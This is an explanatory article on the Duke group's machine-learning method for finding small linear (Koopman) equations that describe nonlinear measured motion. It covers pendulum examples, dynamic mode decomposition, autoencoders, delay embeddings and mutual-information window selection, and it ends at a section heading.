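# The Duke method for finding small linear equations in measured motion

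## The Duke study and the problem it addresses

The Duke method is a machine-learning procedure for describing systems that change over time. It takes in recordings, for example 800 runs of a swinging pendulum, each 40 seconds long, with the pendulum's angle and speed noted every twentieth of a second. It returns three things. The first is an encoder, which turns measurements into a short list of new variables, written z. The second is a decoder, which turns z back into measurements. The third is a set of linear equations that govern z:

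dz/dt = Gz

The term dz/dt is the rate at which each new variable changes, and G is a matrix, a square table of fixed numbers. If z has three variables, G has nine entries, which fully specify the law of motion. The method makes a forecast by encoding recent measurements, running the linear equations forward to the time of interest and decoding the result. Samuel Moore, Brian Mann and Boyuan Chen of Duke University built the method and tested it on nine datasets, from a single pendulum to models of a nerve cell and of the atmosphere.

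### A pendulum and its equations

A pendulum on a rigid rod illustrates most of the vocabulary. Its state is the set of numbers that determine its condition at one moment, which are its angle and its angular velocity, the speed at which the angle changes. The angle alone is not enough, because a pendulum at its lowest point has the same angle whether it is swinging left or right, but where it goes next differs. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about film. A colour frame of 128 by 128 pixels holds 49,152 values, but they don't determine the state because a single frame doesn't show speed.

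From any starting state the pendulum passes through a definite sequence of states, its trajectory. A differential equation is the rule behind the sequence: it gives the rate of change of the state in terms of the state itself. For the pendulum that the Duke group simulated, the rule is a pair of equations:

dθ/dt = ω

dω/dt = −(g/l) sin θ − βω

The angle from the vertical is θ and the angular velocity is ω. Gravity, g, is 9.81 metres per second squared, the length, l, is one metre, and the strength of the friction, β, is 0.2. The first line is just the definition of angular velocity. The second describes how gravity pulls the pendulum back towards the bottom and friction slows it down.

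A system is linear when each variable's rate of change is a fixed weighted sum of the variables. The first line has this form and so does the friction term, but sin θ does not, so the pendulum is nonlinear. A linear oscillator takes the same time over large and small swings. A frictionless one-metre pendulum takes about 2.0 seconds to swing out and back when the swing is small, but about 2.4 seconds when it starts from the horizontal. It takes longer still when it starts closer to upside down.

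With friction, the pendulum ends up hanging still no matter how it is first pushed. This resting state is its attractor, a state or set of states towards which a system settles. An attractor can also be a motion. The mechanism of a pendulum clock gives the pendulum a small kick on every swing, so a swing that is too wide shrinks, one that is somewhat too narrow grows, and both approach the same repeating motion, called a stable limit cycle. A frictionless pendulum also repeats its motion forever, but it has no limit cycle, because a limit cycle must be isolated from other repeating motions and a slightly wider swing of this pendulum would repeat too.

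Some systems have several attractors. One of the Duke experiments used a magnetic pendulum, which a motor sets swinging at a chosen speed and angle. Magnets in the tip and the floor repel each other, according to a caption in SciTechDaily's *This New AI Is Cracking the Hidden Laws of Nature*. A pendulum like this can come to rest on one side or the other. The starting states that lead to a given resting place form its basin of attraction, and the border between two basins can be so intricate that a slightly harder push changes where the pendulum stops.

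### Why anyone wants linear equations

Linear equations have a solution that one can write down once, for every starting point and every later time:

z(t) = e^(Gt) z(0)

The factor e^(Gt) is the matrix version of the ordinary exponential function. Few nonlinear systems have such a convenient formula. Instead, a computer usually advances the state in small steps, from one starting point at a time. The Duke group produced its simulated recordings this way.

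Finding the long-run behaviour takes even less computation, because it follows from the matrix's eigenvalues without any simulation. Eigenvalues are characteristic numbers of a matrix, at most as many as there are variables. The real part of an eigenvalue gives a rate of growth or decay, and the imaginary part gives a frequency. Replacing sin θ by θ makes the pendulum above linear, with eigenvalues −0.1 + 3.13i and −0.1 − 3.13i. The 3.13 means that one full swing takes 2.0 seconds. The −0.1 means that the swings lose half their width about every seven seconds, and because it is negative, every motion dies away. Brunton, Budišić and colleagues (2021) write in *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems*, a long review of the field, that eigenvalues and eigenvectors completely characterise a linear system, while no comparable framework exists for nonlinear ones.

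The example replaced sin θ with θ. Engineers routinely make this substitution, called linearisation, and it works very well close to a resting point. It overstates gravity's turning force by half a percent at 10 degrees from the vertical and by 57 percent at 90 degrees. When the pendulum is balanced upside down, gravity exerts no turning force, but the linear equation gives a larger force there than at any lower position. Someone who had only the linear equation would never learn that the pendulum can balance at the top, or that wide swings take longer.

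Linearisation is more limited still when a system has more than one resting point. Brunton and colleagues use the example of the Duffing oscillator, which can be pictured as a particle moving in a landscape of two valleys with a ridge between them. In its simplest form the equation is d²x/dt² = x − x³, and the particle can rest at the bottom of either valley (x = 1 and x = −1) or at the top of the ridge (x = 0). Linearising in a valley gives a steady oscillation with a single frequency, while linearising on the ridge gives a particle that slides away ever faster. Each description is accurate only near its own point. If friction is added, the particle eventually stops in one valley, but none of the three local equations determines which valley it will reach from a distant starting point.

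The Duke group wanted one set of linear equations that holds across the whole range of the recorded motion. The mathematician Bernard Koopman showed in 1931 that a nonlinear system has a linear description in suitable variables, but it may need many of them. The Duffing oscillator has two state variables, yet earlier researchers had used linear models of it with a hundred variables and sometimes far more, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New AI system helps scientists understand complex systems that change over time*. A model of that size may predict well, but a scientist then has a hundred eigenvalues to interpret, some of which may belong to false modes, components of the model that correspond to nothing in the real system. The study addresses how to reduce the number of variables without ruining the predictions.

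### Where the neural networks come in

For most systems nobody can write down suitable variables by hand, so the Duke group uses neural networks to compute them. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes its inputs through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of what it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained to reproduce their input. The encoder turns the input into a list of numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that list alone. When the list is short, the decoder can rebuild the input well only if the encoder keeps the essential information.

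Moore, Mann and Chen also require the latent variables to change according to dz/dt = Gz as the system moves. Training adjusts the entries of G along with the weights. The encoder and decoder, which are as nonlinear as any other neural network, account for the pendulum's nonlinearity, and the equation for the latent variables is linear.

The word "low-dimensional" in the paper's title can mislead, because it means small compared with earlier linear models. The group's linear model of the pendulum has three latent variables, one more than the pendulum's two state variables.

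### Publication, funding and aims

The paper is *Automated Global Analysis of Experimental Dynamics through Low-Dimensional Linear Embeddings*. Moore, its lead author, was a PhD candidate in Chen's General Robotics Lab at Duke when it came out. The three authors posted it on arXiv, the public server for research papers, on 1 November 2024. The journal *npj Complexity* published it online on 17 December 2025, and Duke's Pratt School of Engineering announced it the same day in *AI Learns to Build Simple Equations for Complex Systems* (2025).

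SciTechDaily gives the publication date as 17 December 2025, but the work can be mistaken for a January 2026 paper because press coverage continued around the new year. The Brighter Side of News names the journal but gives no date. The research had been public for more than thirteen months when the journal published it. The technical details below come from the arXiv version.

Much of the study's funding came from the military. The Army Research Laboratory and the Army Research Office supported the work, as did DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, through its FoundSci and TIAMAT programmes. The National Science Foundation contributed a graduate fellowship.

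According to Duke Pratt School of Engineering, the study is part of a long-term effort by Chen's lab to develop "machine scientists" that would assist in discovery. "This is not about replacing physics," Moore says in the announcement. He sees the method as useful where the physics is unknown, hidden or too cumbersome to write down. Chen stresses that a compact linear model connects to theory that human scientists already have, and eigenvalues do provide such a connection.

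The Duke method keeps the influences that shape the recorded motion, including friction, and looks for variables in which their combined effect is linear. The announcement compares this to predicting a cannonball's flight from its exit speed and angle while ignoring wind, air drag and temperature. That illustration is less apt because it simplifies by leaving out small influences.

### The earlier work on video

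Chen had been working on machine-made variables for some years. Chen worked on the pendulum film study mentioned above as a doctoral student at Columbia University, in a group that included the roboticist Hod Lipson. *Nature Computational Science* published it in July 2022. Its aim was to work out from video alone how many variables a system has and what they might be, a step that comes before finding any equation.

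Chen and colleagues first trained an autoencoder to take two consecutive frames and predict the next two. Its latent list was far shorter than the list of pixels, but still much longer than the state. They then estimated how many independent numbers the list contained by counting the neighbours of data points. If the points lie along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours; if they lie on a surface, the number quadruples, so the rate of increase gives the dimension. A second autoencoder compressed the list to that many variables.

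Chen and colleagues compiled videos of nine systems, including a lava lamp, the flames in a holiday fireplace clip and one of the inflatable figures that wave outside car dealerships. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, has four state variables, and their estimate was 4.7 (Columbia Engineering, 2022). They rounded their estimates to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. This rounding is sensible, but it relies on physics that the researchers supplied.

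The variables were harder to interpret. Two of the four loosely matched the angles of the arms. The team tried to match the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations of known quantities, but nothing fitted well. Each time they restarted the program, they got the same number of variables but different ones. Good predictions had persuaded them that the set was valid, but they could not say what it meant physically.

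Chen moved to Duke in July 2022, and the next study addressed a more technical defect. The first set of variables often jumped from one pair of frames to the next, so their rate of change had little meaning. Huang, Cho and Chen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, penalised such jumps during training and added a second penalty to stop all the trajectories from collapsing into one small region. This produced smooth variables V. They then trained another network, F, to supply the equation of motion, dV/dt = F(V).

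An equation of that kind can be analysed in some of the same ways as a textbook equation. Solving F(V) = 0 gives the resting states, which the decoder can render as pictures even if they never appeared in the films. Linearising F around a resting state gives the frequency of small oscillations. For a pendulum, Huang and colleagues obtained 5.157 radians per second against a true value of 5.425, about 5 percent too low. For a weight on a spring, the simplest oscillator and a linear one, they obtained 10.629 against 8.944, 19 percent too high. They describe such analyses as an initial guide that still needs verification.

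Their equation was still nonlinear, however, and F was a neural network. Its eigenvalues could be found only by linearising F around one resting point at a time, with the limits seen in the Duffing oscillator. Moore, Mann and Chen, who posted their paper weeks later, replaced F with the matrix G. The eigenvalues of G apply to the whole model, so finding a frequency or a rate of decay no longer requires choosing a point to linearise around.

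In exchange, they gave up video input and neighbour-counting. The new method works from measured quantities such as angles and speeds, and they leave video to future research. To decide how many latent variables a system needs, they now train models of many sizes and keep the smallest one that still predicts well.

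## Koopman's idea: coordinates in which nonlinear motion is linear

The mathematical basis of the Duke method is a four-page note from May 1931, *Hamiltonian Systems and Transformations in Hilbert Space* (Koopman, 1931). Koopman followed observables as a system moves, rather than its state. An observable is any function that assigns a number to each state. For a pendulum, the angle, the cube of the angle, the speed, the energy and the height of the tip are all observables.

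Barandes (2025), in *The History of Hilbert-Space Formulations of Classical Physics*, quotes Koopman's definition. In modern notation it reads:

Kᵗh(x) = h(Fᵗ(x))

Here x is the present state, Fᵗ(x) is the state after time t, and h is an observable. The Koopman operator Kᵗ turns h into a new observable, whose value at x is the value h will have after time t. If h is the height of the pendulum's tip and t is one second, the new observable gives, for each starting state, the tip's height one second later.

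This operator is linear even when the system is not. Take a toy system that replaces a number x by x² at every step. The state 3 becomes 9, but the state 6 becomes 36 and not 18, so doubling the state does not double the outcome. Now take the observable h(x) = x, whose next value is x². The next value of the observable 2h is 2x², exactly twice as much. The general proof takes one line:

Kᵗ(a·h₁ + b·h₂)(x) = a·h₁(Fᵗ(x)) + b·h₂(Fᵗ(x)) = a·Kᵗh₁(x) + b·Kᵗh₂(x)

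It relies only on adding two functions by adding their values at the same state. The nonlinearity of Fᵗ doesn't matter, because Fᵗ only determines the state at which the functions are evaluated.

The Koopman operator is linear, but it is generally infinite-dimensional. Two numbers fix the state of a pendulum, but no finite list of observables yields all the others as weighted sums. In the toy system, repeated steps turn the observable x into x², x⁴, x⁸ and so on, and none of these is a weighted sum of the rest. A computer can therefore handle only a finite part of the operator.

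Koopman's original result covered only frictionless mechanics and, more generally, motion that resembles the steady flow of a fluid. It did not cover a pendulum with friction, because all the pendulum's trajectories converge on one point. According to the review by Brunton and colleagues, Igor Mezić and collaborators extended the theory to systems with friction over the past two decades. The Duke study depends on that extension because most of its test systems settle towards attractors.

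### Observables that only grow, decay or turn

For motion in continuous time it is easier to work with rates of change. The generator, G, turns an observable into its rate of change along the motion. With a prime for the rate of change, so that x₁' means dx₁/dt, the chain rule of calculus gives:

Gh = h' = (∂h/∂x₁)·x₁' + (∂h/∂x₂)·x₂'

The factor ∂h/∂x₁ measures how fast h changes when only x₁ changes. For example, the damped pendulum of the previous section has energy ω²/2 − 9.81 cos θ in suitable units. The chain rule gives its rate of change as −0.2ω², the rate at which friction removes energy. The generator and the operator are related by Kᵗ = e^(Gt), the same formula that solves the Duke group's latent equations. Their matrix is also called G because it is meant to reproduce the generator's action on a few well-chosen observables.

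The best observables to choose are eigenfunctions. An eigenfunction φ has a rate of change proportional to itself:

dφ/dt = μφ, and therefore φ(x(t)) = e^(μt) φ(x(0))

The constant μ is its eigenvalue. If μ is real and negative, φ halves every time a fixed interval passes, wherever the motion started. If μ is complex, φ is a complex number whose size grows or shrinks while its angle turns at a steady rate. The energy of a frictionless pendulum never changes, so it is an eigenfunction with μ = 0.

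The toy system also has a useful eigenfunction. For positive x, the logarithm of x² is 2 ln x, so the observable ln x doubles at every step. This one variable replaces the infinite list x, x², x⁴, and so on. However, ln x is undefined at x = 0, where the toy system can rest forever.

Multiplying two eigenfunctions gives another eigenfunction, whose eigenvalue is the sum μ₁ + μ₂. When time advances in steps, an eigenvalue is instead the factor by which the eigenfunction is multiplied at each step, so the two eigenvalues are multiplied rather than added. Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley (2014), in *A Data-Driven Approximation of the Koopman Operator*, illustrate this with a linear system of two variables whose eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.8 per step. Its Koopman operator also has the eigenvalues 0.81, 0.72, 0.64 and infinitely many others. These are genuine eigenvalues, but they add no information,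 because their eigenfunctions can be computed from the first two. A model with many eigenvalues may therefore describe only a few independent motions.

Eigenfunctions also split complicated motion into simple parts. If a measured quantity h is a weighted sum of eigenfunctions, its whole future follows:

h(x(t)) = v₁e^(μ₁t)φ₁(x(0)) + v₂e^(μ₂t)φ₂(x(0)) + …

This sum is the Koopman mode decomposition, which Mezić introduced in 2005. Each eigenfunction's starting value determines how strongly its part of the motion is present, and its eigenvalue determines how that part changes over time. When several quantities are measured, each weight v becomes a list with one entry per quantity, called a Koopman mode. The sum may need infinitely many terms.

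*Automated Global Analysis of Experimental Dynamics through Low-Dimensional Linear Embeddings* (Moore, Mann and Chen, 2024) applies the decomposition to its latent variables and uses the nonlinear decoder to convert them back to measured quantities. The pendulum's angle therefore need not be a weighted sum of the eigenfunctions. This can reduce the number of variables needed, as the next example shows.

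### A nonlinear system that needs one extra variable

Consider two equations with constants a and b:

x₁' = a·x₁

x₂' = b(x₂ − x₁²)

The square makes the second equation nonlinear. Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2016), in *Koopman Invariant Subspaces and Finite Linear Representations of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, treat the square as a variable in its own right. Call it y₃ = x₁². By the chain rule, y₃' = 2x₁·x₁' = 2a·x₁² = 2a·y₃. With y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂, the system becomes:

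y₁' = a·y₁

y₂' = b·y₂ − b·y₃

y₃' = 2a·y₃

These three equations are linear and exact. They hold at any distance from the resting point, unlike the linearised pendulum.

Brunton and colleagues plot this system with a = −0.05 and b = −1, which makes x₂ move quickly and x₁ slowly. If the system starts at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, then y₃ starts at 4, and the linear equations give x₁ = 2e^(−0.05t) and x₂ = 4.44(e^(−0.1t) − e^(−t)). After ten units of time, x₁ is 1.21 and x₂ is 1.63. The linear equations describe the real system only if y₃ starts at the square of y₁. They can also be solved from y₁ = 2 and y₃ = 7, but no state of the real system has those values.

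The eigenfunctions are x₁, x₁² and x₂ − 1.11x₁², with eigenvalues −0.05, −0.1 and −1. The last one decays fastest, so after a short time x₂ is very nearly 1.11x₁². The second equation pulls x₂ toward x₁², but x₁² keeps falling as x₁ shrinks and x₂ lags behind it, so the motion follows a slightly steeper parabola than x₂ = x₁².

Two of the three variables, x₁ and x₂ − 1.11x₁², are enough to recover the state, because the third, the eigenfunction x₁², is the square of x₁. The original x₂ is the second variable plus 1.11 times the square of the first. That leaves two linear equations, but the recovery step is now nonlinear. Recovering x₂ as a weighted sum of the variables requires all three.

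### When a finite list is enough

The example worked because the list of variables was closed, meaning that the rate of change of each variable was a weighted sum of variables on the list. A finite linear model can be exact only if its list of variables is closed, but closure does not guarantee that the model is useful. A constant observable, such as one that equals 7 at every state, forms a closed list by itself but carries no information about the motion. The variables must also determine the state, or at least whatever one wants to predict.

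Any finite set of eigenfunctions is closed, but finding them is difficult. The obvious alternative is to start with the state and keep adding whatever is missing, which soon fails for the pendulum. Its equation contains sin θ, so add that as a variable. The rate of change of sin θ is ω cos θ, which is not on the list either. Adding it gives:

(ω cos θ)' = −9.81 sin θ cos θ − 0.2ω cos θ − ω² sin θ

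Two more observables, sin θ cos θ and ω² sin θ, now have to be added, and their rates of change contain still others. In the first example, the procedure ended after one step because the rate of change of x₁² was a multiple of x₁² itself. The procedure rarely ends this way, so one usually has to stop adding observables at some point and approximate the missing ones, or look for entirely different variables.

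### A limit cycle in three linear equations

A stable limit cycle looks like a harder case, because no linear system has one. When a linear system repeats a motion, it also repeats the same motion at twice the size, so the motion is not isolated. Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, nevertheless give an exact linear description of this system in the plane:

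x₁' = x₁ − x₂ − x₁(x₁² + x₂²)

x₂' = x₁ + x₂ − x₂(x₁² + x₂²)

The system is simpler in terms of the distance r from the origin and the angle around it. The distance obeys r' = r(1 − r²), and the angle increases at a rate of 1. The distance grows inside the circle r = 1 and shrinks outside it. A trajectory that starts at the origin stays there, and every other trajectory spirals towards the circle, going around once every 6.28 units of time.

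Liu and colleagues use three variables:

u = x₁/r, v = x₂/r, w = 1/r² − 1

The first two are the cosine and sine of the angle. Since the angle increases at a rate of 1, u' = −v and v' = u. For the third, the chain rule gives:

w' = −(2/r³)·r' = −(2/r³)·r(1 − r²) = −2(1/r² − 1) = −2w

All three equations are linear. The variables u and v describe a steady rotation, with eigenvalues i and −i. The variable w decays with eigenvalue −2 and is zero exactly on the limit cycle. If the motion starts at r = 0.1, w starts at 99. After three units of time, w has fallen to 0.25 and r has risen to 0.90. After five, r is 0.998. Multiplying u and v by r = 1/√(1 + w) recovers the original state.

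The two equations for u and v, taken alone, allow circles of every size. But u² + v² equals 1 for every state of the real system, so only the circle of radius 1 occurs. The nonlinear change of variables makes the limit cycle isolated.

The description does not cover the origin, where all three formulas divide by zero. Near the origin, w grows without limit, so no finite value of w can represent the resting state there. Liu and colleagues therefore claim the result only for the plane without that point. This hardly matters for forecasting, because any slight push sends the system away from the origin. But a scientist who wanted a complete list of resting states would not find this one in the linear equations.

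### Fitting the matrix to recordings

Both examples started from known equations. When only recordings are available, the simplest approach is dynamic mode decomposition, introduced by the fluid dynamicist Peter Schmid, which uses the measured quantities themselves as variables. One takes pairs of measurements a fixed time step apart, puts the earlier ones in a table X and the later ones in a table X', and uses least squares to find the matrix A that brings AX closest to X'. The eigenvalues of A are multiplication factors per time step. Their logarithms, divided by the length of the step, give growth rates and frequencies.

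The method works well for fluids, where a recording may contain velocities at many points. It first picks out the few spatial patterns that account for most of the variation, then fits a small matrix to their strengths. Brunton and colleagues report in their review that it accurately describes linear and periodic data but cannot capture systems with several resting points or chaos. Measurement noise also biases its eigenvalues, and collecting more data does not remove the bias.

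It can even fail on a pure sine wave. If the wave is the only measurement, A is a single real number, and repeatedly multiplying by a real number cannot reproduce a smooth oscillation. Adding a delayed copy of the measurement solves the problem, because the two values together show whether the wave is rising or falling. The Duke group's delay window builds on the same idea.

In the parabola example, dynamic mode decomposition uses only x₁ and x₂, so it must approximate x₁² with a weighted sum of them. Williams and colleagues proposed extended dynamic mode decomposition to remove this restriction. The user first chooses a dictionary of observables, such as powers and products of the measurements. A computer then evaluates each observable on every measurement and fits the matrix. With the dictionary x₁, x₂ and x₁², the fit can reproduce the three linear equations exactly. Fitting is easy because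 a least-squares problem has no false minima where the computer could get stuck.

Choosing the dictionary is the hard part, and a larger one is not always better. For example, if we add the product x₁x₂ to the three functions that already worked, its rate of change contains x₁³, which is not in the dictionary. The fit therefore replaces x₁³ with the nearest weighted sum of the four functions. If x₁x₂ has weight δ in that sum, the model gains a fourth eigenvalue of −1.05 + δ. The true value is −1.05, so δ is an error, and its size depends on which states the recordings contain. The model can thus include a false mode whose eigenvalue looks no different from the three correct ones.

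More data will not fix this, because Williams and colleagues prove that, as the number of measurements grows, the fit approaches the best approximation the dictionary allows, which is exact only if the dictionary is closed. Brunton and colleagues therefore recommend testing each computed eigenfunction on trajectories to see whether it changes by its supposed factor at each step.

Dictionaries can also grow quickly with the number of variables. Five functions of each variable, multiplied together in all combinations, make 25 functions for two variables and 625 for four. For the 40-variable atmospheric model in the Duke study, there would be about 9 × 10²⁷. Other dictionaries avoid this growth. Williams and colleagues recommend one in which the user chooses the number of functions and centres them on clusters of the data, but they still call the best choice of dictionary an open question.

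### Letting a network choose the variables

A neural network can learn its observables from the data, so nobody has to list them beforehand. Lusch, Kutz and Brunton (2017), in *Deep learning for universal linear embeddings of nonlinear dynamics*, trained an autoencoder together with a matrix. They penalised errors in recovering the state from the latent variables, in advancing the latent variables with the matrix, and in matching the decoded forecasts to the recorded later states. On the parabola example, their network found the correct eigenvalues without being given the term x₁². The Duke method belongs to the same family of methods.

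Other groups built networks that expand the measurements into a much longer list of variables, where linear equations are easier to fit. The matrix in these equations is fixed and so has a fixed set of frequencies, whereas the frequency of a frictionless pendulum varies continuously with the width of its swing. Wide swings also depart from a pure sine wave and contain additional frequencies at three times the basic one, five times and so on. Lusch and colleagues conjecture that the networks are so large because they use many variables to imitate this series.

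Soon after Koopman's note, John von Neumann observed in a 1932 paper, quoted by Barandes, that a continuous range of frequencies seemed to be the general case in classical mechanics. Lusch and colleagues handle such a range with a second network that computes the frequency from the latent variables. Two latent variables are then enough for the frictionless pendulum, but the matrix changes from one trajectory to another, so no single set of eigenvalues applies everywhere.

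Moore and colleagues keep the matrix fixed, and friction helps justify this choice. A damped pendulum passes from wide swings to narrow ones only once before it comes to rest, so an encoder can assign each state a phase that advances at a steady rate by accounting for the delay that the wide, slow swings cause. Brunton and colleagues cite a theorem by which the linear description near a stable resting point extends to its whole basin of attraction. In principle, then, two eigenfunctions are enough for the damped pendulum within that basin. They can still be hard to learn, because with weaker friction the pendulum makes more wide swings, the accumulated delay grows, and the phase changes more sharply with the state.

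Moore and colleagues argue that the earlier methods, including the networks, still need far too many variables for simple systems. They say that extra variables, besides causing false modes, make redundancy and overfitting more likely. A model overfits when it learns chance features of its training data. Examples like the parabola encouraged them to look for much shorter lists of variables, though they acknowledge that nobody knows whether most systems have such a list.

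## The input: how much of the recent past the network sees

The Duke encoder receives a delay window, which contains the present measurement and the measurements from roughly the last second. Moore and colleagues write it as one long list:

X(t) = [x(t), x(t − τ₀), …, x(t − τ_d)]

Here x(t) is everything the instruments record at time t, such as a pendulum's angle and speed, and the delays τ₀ to τ_d reach progressively further back in time. The decoder has to return only the present measurement, x(t).

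### Recovering what nobody measured

The oldest reason for using delayed measurements is that instruments often don't measure the whole state. For example, a single film frame doesn't show a pendulum's speed. Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*. They trained networks to compress short runs of frames from videos of a real pendulum into two variables that predict its motion. With one frame, the variables gave the angle accurately but not the speed. With two frames, a sixtieth of a second apart, they gave both, and longer runs didn't measurably improve the results.

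The mathematician Floris Takens proved a far more general result in 1981. Suppose that a system has n state variables and an instrument records a single quantity, h. Now collect 2n + 1 values of h at equal intervals τ:

y(t) = [h(t), h(t − τ), h(t − 2τ), …, h(t − 2nτ)]

Under mild conditions, this list determines the full state, and a smooth change of variables converts one into the other. For example, the Hodgkin–Huxley model of a nerve cell has four state variables, including the voltage across the cell's membrane. In principle, nine successive voltages are enough to recover the other three variables. Fewer values often suffice. The two video frames were enough for the pendulum, although the theorem guarantees only that five are enough.

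One condition is that h has no symmetry that hides part of the motion. The height of a pendulum's tip doesn't meet this condition because a swing and its mirror image produce the same heights forever, so their windows are identical. The interval τ also must not be a multiple of the system's period, or every entry in the list would be the same. The theorem allows any other τ, but the choice matters with real recordings because the theorem assumes unlimited, noise-free data, as Kugiumtzis points out in *State Space Reconstruction Parameters in the Analysis of Chaotic Time Series*.

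In *Data-driven reconstruction of dynamical systems using Takens' Theorem*, Topel and Ferguson (2026) simulated predators and prey whose numbers rise and fall every 8.95 units of time, then trained a program to work out the number of prey from recent numbers of predators. With eleven values, more than enough to satisfy Takens's condition, the error was about 30 percent when the values were 0.001 units apart and 0.12 percent when they were 1 unit apart. Over many combinations, windows covering less than 1 unit of time gave results no better than guessing the average, while those longer than about 5 units, roughly half a cycle, gave accurate results.

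The two video frames covered less than 2 percent of a swing, so half a cycle is not always necessary. The difference is probably due to the methods. Topel and Ferguson's program first compares windows by the overall distance between them, and the tiny differences between nearly equal values barely affect that distance.

### Why delays help even when nothing is missing

The Duke group's pendulum recordings contain both the angle and the speed, which together make up the pendulum's complete state. Without noise, a single measurement would determine its past and future, so a window of recent measurements would add no information, though it can still make encoding easier.

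The pendulum's angle half a second ago is a complicated nonlinear function of its present angle and speed. The recording supplies the value of this function, so the network doesn't have to learn it. Kamb, Kaiser and colleagues (2018), in *Time-Delay Observables for Koopman*, explain that a list of delayed values is what one gets by applying the Koopman operator to a single observable again and again. Such lists can be closed, in the sense of the previous section. A sine wave of frequency ω, sampled at intervals Δ, obeys

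x(t + Δ) = 2cos(ωΔ)·x(t) − x(t − Δ)

so each new value is a fixed weighted sum of the last two. A sum of several sine waves obeys a longer equation of the same kind, with two past values for each frequency. *On the Structure of Time-delay Embedding in Linear Models* (2019) contains a proof that the frequencies present in a signal determine how many delays a linear model needs. Kamb and colleagues prove a related result for nonlinear systems: if N eigenfunctions are enough to describe the measurements, then N suitable combinations of delayed values follow exactly linear equations.

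A window also helps with noise, because a network that receives twenty slightly wrong measurements instead of one can average out some of the errors.

The Duke group's evidence on the benefit of delayed inputs is mixed. In one comparison, Moore and colleagues added delayed inputs to an earlier type of network, using noise-free simulations of a magnet on a spring. They report that this improved predictions only "marginally" and that changes to the training objective helped much more. In two experiments with noisy pendulum data, described below, the length of the window made a large difference. Averaging out noise could explain these results if it accounts for much of the benefit, but the systems and the training also differed, so the comparison cannot show whether it does.

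### Measuring shared information

A longer window means a larger input, so it is useful to know the shortest one that works. One could train networks with many different windows and compare them, but this is slow. Moore and colleagues instead estimate the length from the recordings before training, using mutual information. This quantity measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

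I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) · log₂[ P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values, and the result is in bits. P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a)·P(b) is what that probability would be if the two were unrelated.

Take a pendulum that swings steadily with a period of two seconds, and note only whether it is left or right of the vertical. Let A be its side now and B its side 0.1 seconds ago. The pendulum passes the bottom once per second, so there is a 10 percent chance that it changed sides in between. The probability is therefore 0.45 for left both times, 0.45 for right both times and 0.05 for each of the two mixed cases. If A and B were unrelated, each of the four cases would have a probability of 0.25. The mutual information is

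I = 0.9·log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1·log₂(0.05/0.25) = 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits

The same calculation for other delays gives:

| Delay | Chance of being on the same side | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100% | 1 bit |
| 0.1 s | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 s | 50% | 0 bits |
| 0.9 s | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 1.0 s | 0% | 1 bit |

The pendulum is always on the opposite side from where it was one second earlier, which is just as informative as if it were always on the same side.

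Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger note in *Estimating Mutual Information* that mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent. Ordinary correlation can be zero even when one variable determines the other. For example, the angle of a pendulum that swings equally to both sides has no correlation with the height of its tip, even though the angle determines the height.

Angles and speeds vary continuously, so researchers usually estimate their mutual information by sorting the values into bins and counting how often each pair of bins occurs. Kraskov and colleagues warn that this introduces systematic errors. These errors should matter less to the Duke group, who use the delays at which the mutual information rises and falls rather than its exact size.

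### Choosing the window before training

The procedure calculates the mutual information between each state variable now and every state variable, including itself, at an earlier time, and repeats this for many delays. Each pairing gives one curve, so a system with two variables has four curves and one with four variables has sixteen. If the curves repeat, the window of past data the network sees should cover one full cycle. If they don't, it should be long enough for every curve to reach a local minimum.

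This adapts an older rule by Andrew Fraser and Harry Swinney. *Selecting embedding delays* (2023) explains that they used mutual information to choose the interval between neighbouring entries in Takens's list, so that each entry would repeat as little as possible of the one before. The usual choice is the interval at the first minimum of the mutual information curve, although some curves have no clear minimum. Moore and colleagues instead use the curves to choose the length of the whole window.

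Kugiumtzis had already argued that the total length of the window is the important quantity. In data from a fluid experiment, measurements 20 samples apart were almost unrelated, but measurements 40 samples apart were strongly correlated, so a list with entries every 20 samples would still contain a lot of repetition. Kugiumtzis recommended a window at least as long as the average time the system takes to go once around its attractor.

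Moore and colleagues based their rule on two experiments with simulated data. They list 25 trials per strategy, which presumably means they trained 25 models for each window length.

The first experiment used the single pendulum, with 560 runs for training and 240 for testing. The group added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 and trained models with three latent variables. The mutual information rose and fell almost periodically as the delay increased. Lengthening the window reduced the prediction error until the window covered one full cycle of the mutual information. Beyond that length, the gains were small.

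The second used a double pendulum, with 1,050 runs for training and 450 for testing, noise of 0.03 and 60 latent variables. Its motion is chaotic, and its curves did not repeat. Some reached a local minimum at a delay of about 0.6 seconds, and the last reached theirs at about 1.25 seconds. The prediction error also levelled off at about 1.25 seconds.

### One cycle of information is half a swing

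Moore and colleagues conclude that for periodic systems the window should include "one full period of information". In their main pendulum model the window was 1.05 seconds, just over half the 2.0 seconds that a small swing of the one-metre pendulum takes out and back, so "one full period" does not fit one full swing of the pendulum.

The left-and-right example suggests why, though this explanation is an inference and does not come from the Duke paper. Half a swing ago, the pendulum was at the mirror image of its present position and moving the opposite way, so its earlier angle was the present one with the sign changed. Martini and colleagues note that smooth, reversible transformations leave mutual information unchanged, and a change of sign is one of these. The information would then repeat every half swing, or about once a second.

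The same reasoning explains why the group also found that the curves comparing angle with speed are out of phase with those comparing each variable with itself. In a small swing, the angle a quarter of a period ago is proportional to the present speed, so the angle–speed curves peak where the others dip.

The match is only approximate for wide swings. When the pendulum starts from the horizontal, half a swing takes about 1.2 seconds, slightly longer than the window.

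### How far to trust the rule

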